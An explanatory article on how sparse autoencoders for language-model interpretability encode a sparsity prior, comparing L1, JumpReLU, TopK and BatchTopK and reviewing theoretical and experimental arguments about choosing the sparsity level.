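# Sparsity as a prior in sparse autoencoders, and how to choose the sparsity level

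## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it assumes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to try to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. For each piece of text, the SAE produces a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and each number is meant to stand for one concept. Whoever trains the SAE must choose, directly or indirectly, how many of the numbers will be nonzero at a time. Researchers disagree about how to make that choice and whether any choice is correct.

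A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which typically has a few thousand coordinates. Individual coordinates are hard to interpret because each one tends to respond to many unrelated concepts. SAE research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that the network represents each concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions for the concepts present, each scaled by its strength. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A concept that the network represents in this way is called a feature, whether or not anyone has found it.

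A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more if they may overlap slightly. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, state the superposition hypothesis as three conditions on an activation. First, the set of directions is overcomplete, meaning much larger than the number of dimensions. Second, its coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions, stays below some small ε. Third, at most k directions contribute to the activation, with k far smaller than the number available. These conditions apply to one activation at a time and don't specify which features tend to occur together or how the features of one token relate to those of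 the next.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition without knowing the features beforehand. Its encoder turns an activation x into a code z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = g(W(x − c) + e)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here W is a matrix, c and e are constant offsets, and g is a nonlinear function, in the simplest case the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is called a latent. The dictionary D has one column per latent, which is the direction the SAE adds to its reconstruction when that latent is active. Training adjusts W, D, c and e. Older papers often used "feature" for both the network's concepts and the SAE's hidden units, which makes it hard to ask whether the two match.

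The code is much longer than the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper that uses the Gemma Scope collection of SAEs for one of Google's Gemma 2 models, works with about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers, nearly 426,000 in all. With that much room an SAE that had only to reproduce its input could do so in countless uninterpretable ways. The training loss therefore has two parts:

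loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, in which S measures how much of the code is in use and λ sets how heavily that counts. (Many SAEs have a further term that revives latents which have stopped firing altogether.)

The most direct choice for S is the number of nonzero latents. The SAE's L0 is the average of this number over tokens. The true L0 is the average number of features active in the network per token. It is known only for synthetic data, where the experimenter chooses which features are active.

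### Four ways of setting the sparsity

The number of nonzero latents is hard to minimise directly. It stays constant under small changes and then jumps, so gradient descent has no slope to follow, and finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general. Early SAEs replaced the count with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the latents. The L1 norm has a slope everywhere except at zero, but it penalises size as well as number, so it shrinks the latents that should be active as well as those that should not. It can also be reduced without making the latents any sparser, because halving every latent and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Trainers prevent this by fixing the length of each direction at one or, as *Jumping Ahead* (2024) describes, by weighting each latent in the penalty by the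 length of its direction.

JumpReLU SAEs return to penalizing the number of active latents, L0. Each latent has its own positive threshold. Values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero, so the threshold determines whether a latent is active without changing how strongly it activates. Because the count still has no usable gradient, training relies on straight-through estimators, which substitute an artificial one. The trainer sets the penalty weight λ and learns the resulting L0 only after training. Reaching a particular L0 therefore takes repeated runs, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) considers a major drawback.

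TopK SAEs drop the penalty. The encoder keeps the K largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is K by construction, whether the token is a comma or a rare surname. BatchTopK pools a batch of tokens, say 500, and keeps the 500 × K largest latents across the pool. Individual tokens can then use more or fewer than K latents while the average stays at K. K also need not be a whole number, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train one SAE with K = 1.8. After training, they replace the pooled selection with a single global threshold, so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in its batch.

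TopK and BatchTopK set L0 directly, while the L1 and JumpReLU methods control it through λ. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, the trainer must choose a sparsity level in either case.

### The loss as a statement about probability

Before SAEs existed, Olshausen and Field used nearly the same loss for sparse coding, a method they tried on photographs of natural scenes. *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes* (Olshausen, 1996) explains what that loss means in terms of probability.

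Suppose an activation comes about in two steps. First a code z comes from some prior distribution, which describes what codes are like before anyone looks at the activation. Then the dictionary turns the code into an activation, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every coordinate: x = Dz + noise. (The offset c plays no part in the argument, so x here stands for the activation with c already subtracted.) The probability of seeing x, given z, is

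p(x | z) ∝ exp(−‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ²)

For the prior, let each latent follow a Laplace distribution of scale b, independently of the others. This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, with b as the average absolute size of a latent:

p(z) = Πᵢ (1/2b) exp(−|zᵢ| / b)

By Bayes' rule the probability of a code, given the activation, is proportional to the product of the two. The most probable code maximises that product, or equivalently minimises its negative logarithm:

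−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + (1/b) Σᵢ |zᵢ| + constant

Multiplying through by 2σ² does not move the minimum, and leaves

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|, with λ = 2σ²/b

which is the loss of an SAE with an L1 penalty. (A ReLU yields no negative latents, so strictly the prior is the right-hand half of the Laplace distribution; λ comes out the same.) The sparsity penalty is a prior written as a cost. Noisy activations call for a larger λ, since more of what looks like signal is accident, and so does a small b, a prior belief that latents stay close to zero. Trainers do not measure σ² or b. They pick λ, which fixes only the ratio: λ = 1 goes with σ² = 0.25 and b = 0.5, and equally well with σ² = 1 and b = 2.

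As an example, we use the first of those pairs, a dictionary with two perpendicular directions of length one, and an activation whose projections on them are 2.0 and 0.3. Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each latent separately. For the first latent, (2.0 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 1.5, where it equals 1.75; the accurate value z = 2.0 gives 2. For the second, (0.3 − z)² + z is smallest at z = 0, where it equals 0.09; z = 0.3 gives 0.3. The most probable code is therefore (1.5, 0). In general, the solution subtracts λ/2 from every projection and sets any negative result to zero.

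The exact zero comes from the corner in |z| at the origin. The penalty's slope stays at λ all the way down to zero, so a latent stays at zero if activating it would improve the fit by less than it adds to the penalty. A Gaussian prior would give a squared penalty, whose slope shrinks to zero at the origin, so the second latent would be small but active.

Doubling b to 1, with everything else unchanged, gives λ = 0.5, so the amount subtracted is 0.25 and the code becomes (1.75, 0.05). The same activation, under the same dictionary, now has two active latents instead of one because the trainer's assumption changed.

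| How the trainer sets sparsity | Setting | Is L0 fixed directly? | Code for projections 2.0 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | λ = 1 | no | 1.5 and 0 |
| L1 penalty | λ = 0.5 | no | 1.75 and 0.05 |
| L0 penalty with JumpReLU | λ = 1 | no | 2.0 and 0 |
| TopK | K = 1 | yes, for every token | 2.0 and 0 |
| TopK | K = 2 | yes, for every token | 2.0 and 0.3 |
| BatchTopK | K = 1 | yes, on average | depends on the rest of the batch |

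### Where the Laplace reading stops

The derivation keeps only the most probable code from the posterior, the distribution over codes that Bayes' rule gives. In the example, the second latent's posterior peaks at zero but spreads to values on either side, and the SAE outputs only the 0. Learning the dictionary properly would require averaging over all codes that could have produced each activation. Olshausen notes that this average is an intractable integral and that sparse coding instead evaluates the integrand at its peak, which is reasonable if the noise is small. With this shortcut, the dictionary's directions grow without bound unless something holds their length fixed, the same loophole as before. Better approximations exist. *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs* (Velychko, Damm and colleagues, 2023) derives an objective for the same Laplace model that works with a distribution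 over codes.

It is also odd to call the Laplace distribution a sparse prior. It peaks at zero, but it is continuous, so a random draw from it is almost never exactly zero. *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) makes this point and adds that a prior that produces exact zeros has to be a "spike and slab" prior, which puts some probability on zero itself and spreads the rest over other values. The zeros in an L1 SAE come from taking the peak of the posterior. The Laplace formula therefore only loosely expresses the assumption that most latents are zero on any given token.

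The other three methods come nearer to it, and none of them has a Laplace prior. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) works out what each assumes about the support, the set of latents active on a token. TopK's implied prior gives equal probability to every set of exactly K latents and zero to any other set, and treats all strengths within the chosen set as equally likely up to some maximum. JumpReLU with its L0 penalty lets the number of active latents vary, and each additional one lowers the probability by a constant factor. BatchTopK also lets the number vary but fixes the average at K. TopK has no λ, so the relation λ = 2σ²/b does not apply to it, but choosing K is similar in that it sets, before any data come in, how many latents a token should need.

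The encoder is another departure, because it estimates the code in a single pass, whereas finding the most probable code means solving an optimisation problem for each activation. For the two perpendicular directions above, a ReLU encoder that takes the projections and subtracts λ/2 gives exactly the right code. When directions overlap, as superposition requires, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity generally won't find the best code. The difference in loss between the encoder's code and the best code is the amortization gap, and Mencattini and colleagues note that it can remain above zero even where better sparse codes exist. A poor code from an SAE may therefore be due to the encoder rather than the prior.

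A more basic objection is that nobody has to read a penalty as a prior. In *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective*, Starck, Donoho and colleagues (2013) argue that an L1 penalty only requires the sorted coefficients to decay quickly, and that an incorrect prior does not necessarily lead to a wrong solution. They were answering cosmologists who had rejected sparse methods for maps of the cosmic microwave background because its coefficients are Gaussian, not Laplacian. Their best example is compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from fewer measurements than it has coordinates. There, an L1 penalty can recover an exactly sparse signal perfectly even though the signal clearly does not follow a Laplace prior.

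That is a fair warning against treating every mismatch as damage, but it applies less to SAEs. Starck and colleagues already know their dictionary (for the microwave background, the spherical harmonics) and only have to find the coefficients, whereas an SAE also has to learn the dictionary, using codes that the penalty has shaped.

### Three assumptions in one formula

Written out for a text of T tokens, the loss of an L1 SAE is

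Σₜ [ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λ Σᵢ |zₜᵢ| ]

and the penalty corresponds to three separate assumptions about the codes. A prior is misspecified when it does not match the process that produced the data, and each of the three can be misspecified while the other two hold.

The sparsity prior is the assumption that each latent is usually zero. The trainer sets it through the shape of the penalty and its weight λ, or through K. The prior is misspecified when the number of active features differs from the number the setting implies, for instance when 200 features are active on a typical token and the trainer chose K = 50. It is also misspecified, more subtly, when some features fire much more often than others, because the formula uses the same scale b for all latents. A feature like "noun" should fire often, and one like "French poetry" rarely. Olshausen suggested in 1996 that each coefficient could have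 its own scale.

The inner sum makes the prior treat latents as independent within a token. Adding penalties across latents is the same as multiplying their probabilities, so knowing that one latent is active doesn't change the prior odds of another. This form of the independence prior is misspecified whenever features occur together more or less often than chance would predict. For example, "North America" makes "country" more likely, and a token about French poetry is rarely also about Harry Potter, yet the penalty for an unlikely pair of latents equals the penalty for a natural pair of the same strength. TopK departs only slightly from strict independence and favours no pair over any other. With K = 50 and 16,384 latents, any given latent has a prior chance of 0.305% of being active, which drops to 0.299% once another latent is known to be active.

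The outer sum over tokens gives the third assumption, that codes are independent and identically distributed across tokens, as Lubana and colleagues prove for all four kinds of SAE. For a given encoder and dictionary, shuffling the tokens of a novel along with their activations leaves the total loss unchanged. The activations do carry context, because the language model has already mixed information from earlier tokens into them, but the loss has no term that rewards a code for resembling the previous token's code. The assumption can be wrong in two ways. Features may persist, so that a token in a story about a trial is likely to share features with the token before it. The distribution may also drift, so that tokens late in a text have more active features than tokens near its beginning, in which case no single K suits both.

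Only the first of the three assumptions is part of the linear representation hypothesis as Mencattini and colleagues state it. The loss adds the other two, which are both kinds of independence.

### Why more data does not remove the prior

In textbook Bayesian statistics, a bad prior matters less as data accumulates. Someone estimating a coin's bias with a prior worth ten imaginary tosses can ignore that prior after a million real ones, because the prior is counted only once and every toss adds evidence.

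In an SAE, however, more data doesn't weaken the prior on the codes, because every token adds a new code to infer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train SAEs with 32,768 latents on 500 million tokens each. Each run has to determine one dictionary and 500 million codes, and each code has only a single activation as evidence. In the formula above, doubling T doubles both the penalty and the reconstruction error, so λ still sets the balance between them. The latent that came out at 1.5 instead of 2.0 will still come out at 1.5 on other such tokens, however many there are.

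Even a very precise activation does not determine its code without the prior. The dictionary has more directions than the space has dimensions, so many different codes reproduce the same activation equally well. Olshausen describes these codes as a ridge along which the likelihood is constant, so the prior alone determines which of them is chosen.

All tokens share one dictionary, so more tokens give a more precise estimate of the dictionary that minimises the average loss, including the sparsity penalty. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and fire together at strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each feature has an L1 penalty of 2λ on that token. An SAE with a single latent pointing halfway between them also reconstructs the activation exactly, with one value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Under TopK with K = 1, only the merged latent can reconstruct the activation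 exactly. The merged latent fits badly on tokens where only one of the features fires, so which dictionary has the lower average loss depends on how often the features fire together and on the sparsity setting. Once there are enough tokens to estimate those frequencies, adding more doesn't change which dictionary that is.

The prior's scale could instead be learned from the data along with the dictionary. Olshausen gave an update rule for this but saw that the learned prior may drift toward a flat one, which penalises nothing. This can happen because sparse coding uses only the most probable code for each input, and a flat prior always permits perfect reconstruction.

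## The case for expecting features to be sparse

More training data doesn't weaken the sparsity prior, so the reasons for accepting it must come from outside the training run. Researchers have offered five reasons, listed below roughly from strongest to weakest. They are followed by three experimental findings that seem to count against the prior.

### Most concepts have no bearing on most text

A language model has to handle French poetry, tax law and the rules of cricket, but hardly any sentence involves all of these. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King and aren't part of a clause about music. If a network's features correspond even loosely to concepts like these, most features should be inactive on any given token. This is the strongest argument for expecting sparse features because it needs no theory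 of how networks store information, and anyone can check its premise by reading a page of text.

The rarity of individual features does not determine how many are active at once. The true L0, meaning the average number of features active per token, equals the sum of all the features' firing frequencies, whether or not the features are independent. If each feature is active on 0.2% of tokens, an average token has 32 active features when there are 16,000 in total, and 2,000 when there are a million. Nobody knows how many features a real language model has. Some features, such as "noun", are also active on many tokens.

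### Storing extra features requires that few are active together

In superposition, feature directions overlap, so each active feature slightly changes the measured value of every other one. Suppose the directions are random in a space of d dimensions, and a later layer measures a feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. Every other direction overlaps with it by about 1/√d, with a random sign. If k other features are active at strength 1, their contributions partly cancel and leave an error of about √(k/d). In 2,000 dimensions, 20 active features give an error of 0.1, 200 give 0.32, and 2,000 give an error as large as the feature itself. A network can therefore hold far more features than dimensions and still measure them, provided that the number active at once stays well below the number of dimensions.

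In 2022 Elhage and colleagues tested whether training leads networks to make this trade. They built inputs x of n numbers and treated each number as one feature. Each was zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the input into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction the network assigns to feature i. The loss was the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters chose. For comparison, they trained the same network without the ReLU.

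With five features that were always active and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network without a ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. In larger networks, with 400 features and 30 dimensions, opposite pairs were the usual arrangement over a wide range of sparsity levels.

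The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why. An opposite pair stores the features as h = x₁ − x₂ and recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is active, at 0.8, then h = 0.8 and the network recovers 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the second is also active, at 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the network recovers 0.3 and 0, which is wrong for both. The pair therefore fails only when both features are active. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and let the two features matter equally. With b at zero, the pair's expected error is p²/3. The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the average for the other, which has an expected error of p/3 − p²/4. The pair has the lower error whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

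In the preprint *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, independent researcher Bal (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 dimensions and three random seeds per setting. With 40 features, 74% shared dimensions at S = 0.3. With 80 or 160 features, none did at S = 0.3 and about half did at S = 0.6. The networks must have dropped most of the features that shared nothing, because 20 dimensions can't hold 160 perpendicular directions. From S = 0.8 upwards, no feature in any of these networks had a dimension to itself. A control with 20 features should have produced no sharing, yet 82% of its features seemed to share dimensions at S = 0.99. This was due to incomplete training, and it disappeared when Bal raised the number of steps from 1,500 to 8,000.

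The experimenters set S themselves, so these experiments show how sparsity leads to superposition. The argument for SAEs runs in the other direction, inferring that language models' features must be sparse because the models have more features than dimensions. That inference is sound if the premise is true, but the evidence for the premise is indirect. It consists largely of neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones. The argument also requires only weak sparsity. Features active on half of all inputs would be sparse enough for an opposite pair, though most people wouldn't call them sparse.

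The toy networks also merged some features. Elhage and colleagues gave a two-dimensional network six features in three pairs, with the two features in each pair always active together. When features were active on 5% of inputs or fewer, the network gave each one its own direction. As activity rose, it merged one pair after another, storing only the direction halfway between the two features, and by around 25% it had merged all three. If a language model does the same, its activations don't contain the separate directions, and no sparsity setting will recover them.

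### A Gaussian prior cannot single out directions

Take two features with perpendicular directions, and suppose that their strengths follow independent Gaussian distributions with equal variance. The probability of a code is then

p(z₁, z₂) ∝ exp(−(z₁² + z₂²) / 2σ²)

which depends only on the distance of (z₁, z₂) from the origin. Rotation leaves that distance alone. We can turn both dictionary directions by any angle, turn the codes to compensate, and get the same activations with the same probabilities. No amount of data could favour one pair of directions over another. The general problem is worse, since, as Agarwal, Anandkumar and Netrapalli (2013), in *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries*, note, a table of activations has infinitely many factorisations into a dictionary and codes unless something constrains them. A Gaussian prior with unequal variances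 does pick out directions if they must be perpendicular, but these are the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. There are never more of them than dimensions, and they need not match any concept.

Under a Laplace prior, the penalty is a sum of absolute values instead of squares, and rotating the directions changes that sum. The table compares the true directions with a pair rotated by 45 degrees.

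| Active features | Code with true directions | Code with turned directions | Sum of squares, true and turned | Sum of absolute values, true and turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the first, at strength 1 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.41 |
| the second, at strength 1 | (0, 1) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.41 |
| both, at strength 1 | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) | 2 and 2 | 2 and 1.41 |

The Laplace prior penalizes the true directions less than the rotated ones when only one feature is active, and more when both are. Suppose both are active on a fraction q of the tokens where at least one is. The average penalty is then 1 + q for the true directions, while the penalty for the rotated ones is always 1.41. The prior therefore favors the true directions only if the features are active separately often enough to keep q below about 41%.

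The rotation argument supports a non-Gaussian prior, but not necessarily a sparse one. For example, if two features have independent strengths spread evenly between −1 and 1, their combined values fill a square. The square's sides show the two feature directions, even though neither feature is sparse. Independent component analysis, an older method that looks for statistically independent components, can use any such departure from the Gaussian shape. The case for a sparse prior in particular depends on the nature of text and on superposition.

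### Sparse codes can be unique

Of the many codes that reproduce the same activation, at most one can be very sparse, as David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003. Let the dictionary's directions have length one and let μ be its coherence. If some code with k nonzero entries reproduces the activation exactly, and

k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2

then every other code that reproduces it has more nonzero entries. Under the same condition, choosing the code with the smallest L1 norm finds it.

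The uniqueness part has a short proof. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k nonzero entries, gave the same activation. Subtracting one from the other leaves a combination of at most 2k directions that adds up to zero, so the direction with the largest coefficient must be canceled by the other directions, of which there are at most 2k − 1. Each can cancel at most a fraction μ of it, so together they can cancel at most a fraction (2k − 1)μ. If (2k − 1)μ < 1, the cancellation is incomplete and the two codes can't both exist. Rearranging this inequality gives the condition.

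The condition is very demanding for anything like a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds a synthetic substitute for language-model activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The average feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15, so μ, the largest overlap in the whole dictionary, must be at least that. The guarantee then covers only k below (1 + 1/0.15)/2 = 3.83, or at most three active features, while the synthetic model's true L0 is 34. Spacing the directions more evenly would still not extend the guarantee to 34 features. The Welch bound, a standard limit on how far apart directions can be, implies that 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.035, and even at 0.035 the guarantee would cover only 14 active features.

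A code that fails the condition can still be unique, because Donoho and Elad's result has to hold for the worst dictionary with a given coherence. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that for almost every dictionary in n dimensions, no two codes with at most k nonzero entries give the same activation, provided n is at least 2k. In 768 dimensions, that allows up to 384 active features, so 34 is well within the limit.

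That still assumes a known dictionary, and an SAE has to learn its dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar address this as well. If the samples are varied enough, any dictionary that reproduces all of them with k-sparse codes must match the true one, up to the order and scale of the directions and an error proportional to the noise. The number of samples that they prove sufficient is

m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

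where m is the number of features and C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 features and k = 34 this comes to more than 10¹¹⁰ samples, against the 500 million tokens per SAE in *Sparse but Wrong*. Far fewer might be enough, but no one has proved it for this general setting, and there is no known efficient procedure that finds the dictionary in general. The theorem also requires the learned dictionary to have at least as many directions as the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that SAEs for language models are always narrower than that, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

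Agarwal and colleagues prove a less general result, but their algorithm runs in reasonable time. It groups samples that share one dictionary direction and estimates the direction from each group. The number of samples it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The proof requires that the number of active features grow no faster than the fourth root of the number of dimensions. For 768 dimensions, the fourth root is about 5.3, which is far below 34, although the proof leaves a constant factor unspecified. The proof also assumes that each sample's active features are chosen uniformly at random, which is the simplest form of the independence prior within a token.

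These theorems assume that k is already known, so they don't show how to choose it. In one result, Garfinkle and Hillar instead minimise the total number of nonzero entries subject to a limit η on the reconstruction error, and the sparsity level follows from the solution. But the trainer then has to set η, the amount of each activation that counts as noise, which they don't know either.

### Sparse coding of natural images

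The oldest evidence comes from Bruno Olshausen and David Field's 1996 work on photographs. The dictionary they learned consisted mostly of small filters that respond to an edge at a particular place and angle, although nothing in the loss specified edges. The filters resembled the response patterns that physiologists had measured decades earlier in simple cells, a type of neuron in the mammalian visual cortex.

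The result is persuasive because of that independent measurement. SAE researchers have no separate record of a language model's features to compare with a learned dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar observe that other researchers have found similar filters using other algorithms and image collections, which suggests that the filters reflect the images more than the method. But if algorithms with different penalties all learn edges, we can't use the edges to determine which penalty was right. Photographs are also only an analogy for a language model's activations, so this is the weakest of the five arguments.

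### Random networks also yield interpretable latents

People often take the interpretability of SAE latents as a sign that networks represent concepts sparsely. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs, mostly TopK with K = 32, on the open Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with the weights replaced by random numbers of matching mean and variance. For 100 latents from each SAE, another language model wrote an explanation of when the latent fires, then used that explanation to judge which tokens in new examples had activated it.

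For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks were about the same, though in the smallest models the trained networks did better. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that replaced a token's usual vector with fresh random noise each time the token occurred. A random network has learned nothing, so a good interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found features the network learned in training.

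The result may also undermine the sparsity prior, depending on where the random networks' sparse latents come from. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations. First, the sparsity may come from the text. If an activation is a sparse sum x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with a different dictionary, so random layers can pass the structure along. This would fit the argument from irrelevance very well. Second, random layers may create activations that merely look sparse. In a toy experiment, the outputs of a small random network had fairly sparse codes even when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no sparse structure. The second explanation would be more troubling, because an SAE could then find sparse latents in activations that have no sparse causes. The experiments give some support to both explanations but don't establish which is correct.

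The latents from trained and random networks do differ in kind. Heap and colleagues found that in trained models, each latent's activity was spread over a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract features. Latents from random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. An earlier study of chess-playing networks, by Karvonen and colleagues, also found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts, such as the knight fork, need not be rare in the way that a word like "serendipitous" is. If so, a random chess network has less sparsity in its inputs to pass on to its activations.

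### Some latents are active much of the time

SAEs trained under a sparsity constraint still contain latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Some researchers saw these dense latents as a training fault and tried to remove them with extra penalties. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) argues that many of them reflect something real in the language model.

Their main experiment used layer 25 of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. They found the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense latents, removed it from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had very few dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE had dense latents again. Dense latents also tended to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Since a latent's activation can't be negative, an SAE needs such a pair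 to represent a quantity that varies in both directions along one line.

Several groups of dense latents had recognisable functions. Some tracked the token's position in a sentence, paragraph or text, which is useful information at every step. Others fired on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs rather than on words like "the" and "in". Near the output, some raised or lowered the probability of every next token beginning with a certain letter. One pair tracked the uncertainty of the model's prediction, and removing the pair's direction changed that uncertainty.

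This is good evidence against a prior that treats every feature as rare, but weaker evidence that each dense latent represents a dense feature. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The removal experiment can't distinguish the two cases because it removes everything in the subspace, whether one dense feature or many sparse ones.

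Even if all the dense latents were genuine, most of the dictionary would still be sparse. At layer 25, the 21 dense latents associated with letters made up 20% of all dense latents, so there were roughly 105 in a dictionary of about 16,000. But dense latents have a much larger effect on L0. Each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, so together they add at least 10 to the average number of active latents per token. With K = 20, at most half of the active latents would be left on average for everything that distinguishes one topic from another, unless the SAE dropped some of the dense ones.

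### Some features need more than one direction

The linear representation hypothesis, in its usual form, gives each feature a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found exceptions. In the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do the months of the year. A circle needs two dimensions, but two one-dimensional features also span a plane, so the paper defines when a plane holds one feature instead of two. It calls a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of two independent parts. The weekday circle was closer to irreducible than typical groups of latents.

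They found the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and examining the activations that each group reconstructs. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results indicated that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. The shape is still contested. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), whose title rejects the circle, includes tests on Llama-3.1-8B with 6,720 prompts that express degrees of uncertainty between two weekdays. If the days turned out to be separate spokes, one direction per day would describe them well enough.

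Engels and colleagues keep the sparsity prior and object only to the assumption that each feature is a single direction. In their revised superposition hypothesis, an activation is still a sum of a few active features out of very many, but each feature may occupy a small subspace of its own. The number of active latents may then differ from the number of active features. An SAE could represent the weekday circle with four latents, one for each end of two perpendicular axes, and most days would activate two of them. Or it could have seven latents around the circle, one for each day, and activate one at a time. Engels and colleagues expect the sparsity penalty to favour something like the second solution. The network represents one feature either way, but "Tuesday" adds 2 to L0 in the first SAE and 1 in the second. For features of this kind, a trainer could not work out how many latents should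 be active even from a complete list of what the network represents.

### How much sparsity the arguments support

There is good reason to expect an L0 far below the number of features and well below the number of dimensions. In a space of 2,000 dimensions, K = 20 and K = 200 both fit that description, and the difference can matter a great deal. On toy data with known features, Heap and colleagues found that SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered the features almost perfectly within a certain range of λ and did worse outside it.

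Bal trained TopK SAEs on a toy network with eight dimensions that represented 22 of its 32 features. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, so an average input had about one of the 22 active. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. The SAEs recovered 53% of the 22 features with K = 6 and all of them with K = 4. Both values of K are smaller than the number of dimensions and much smaller than the number of features, so the general case for sparsity would not have given a trainer a reason to choose 4 over 6.

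## The view that the sparsity level is a free choice

The general case for sparsity permits any L0 well below the number of dimensions, and many researchers do not narrow the choice further. They train SAEs at several sparsity levels, publish them all and let users pick. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reject this approach, which they describe as treating L0 as a "neutral design choice". On this view, too high an L0 makes an SAE's codes dense and so spoils it, but all sufficiently low values are equally valid. The view is more a working habit than a stated thesis, and most of the evidence for it comes from work on other questions.

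### Plotting sparsity against reconstruction error

The habit of treating sparsity as a free choice goes with a plot of reconstruction error against mean L0. To make the plot, a researcher fixes the type of SAE and the number of latents, then trains a series of SAEs, changing only λ or K. Each SAE gives one point, and the points form a curve that slopes downwards because an SAE with more active latents can reconstruct activations more accurately. If the curve for a second type of SAE lies below the first, the second type reconstructs better at every L0, and researchers count it as the better design. The plot doesn't rank two SAEs on the same curve, because one is sparser and the other is more accurate.

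Researchers measure reconstruction error in two ways. The first is the squared error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. The second is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The second measure is closer to what matters for the model but can be hard to interpret. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2% on a scale where setting the activation to zero scores 0% and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%. Yet with the reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

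Gao and colleagues used these plots to argue for TopK. With 32,768 latents, TopK SAEs had a lower squared error at a given L0 than ReLU SAEs and about the same error as Gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. With 131,072 latents, TopK did better on next-token prediction in GPT-2 small than all the other methods it was compared with.

A month later, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for JumpReLU in *Jumping Ahead*. They trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Google's Gemma 2 9B. At any given L0, JumpReLU was more accurate than Gated and at least as accurate as TopK. They also had a language model explain 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs and scored the explanations. They grouped SAEs with very different L0s when reporting these scores, which is reasonable if the sparsity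 level is a matter of preference.

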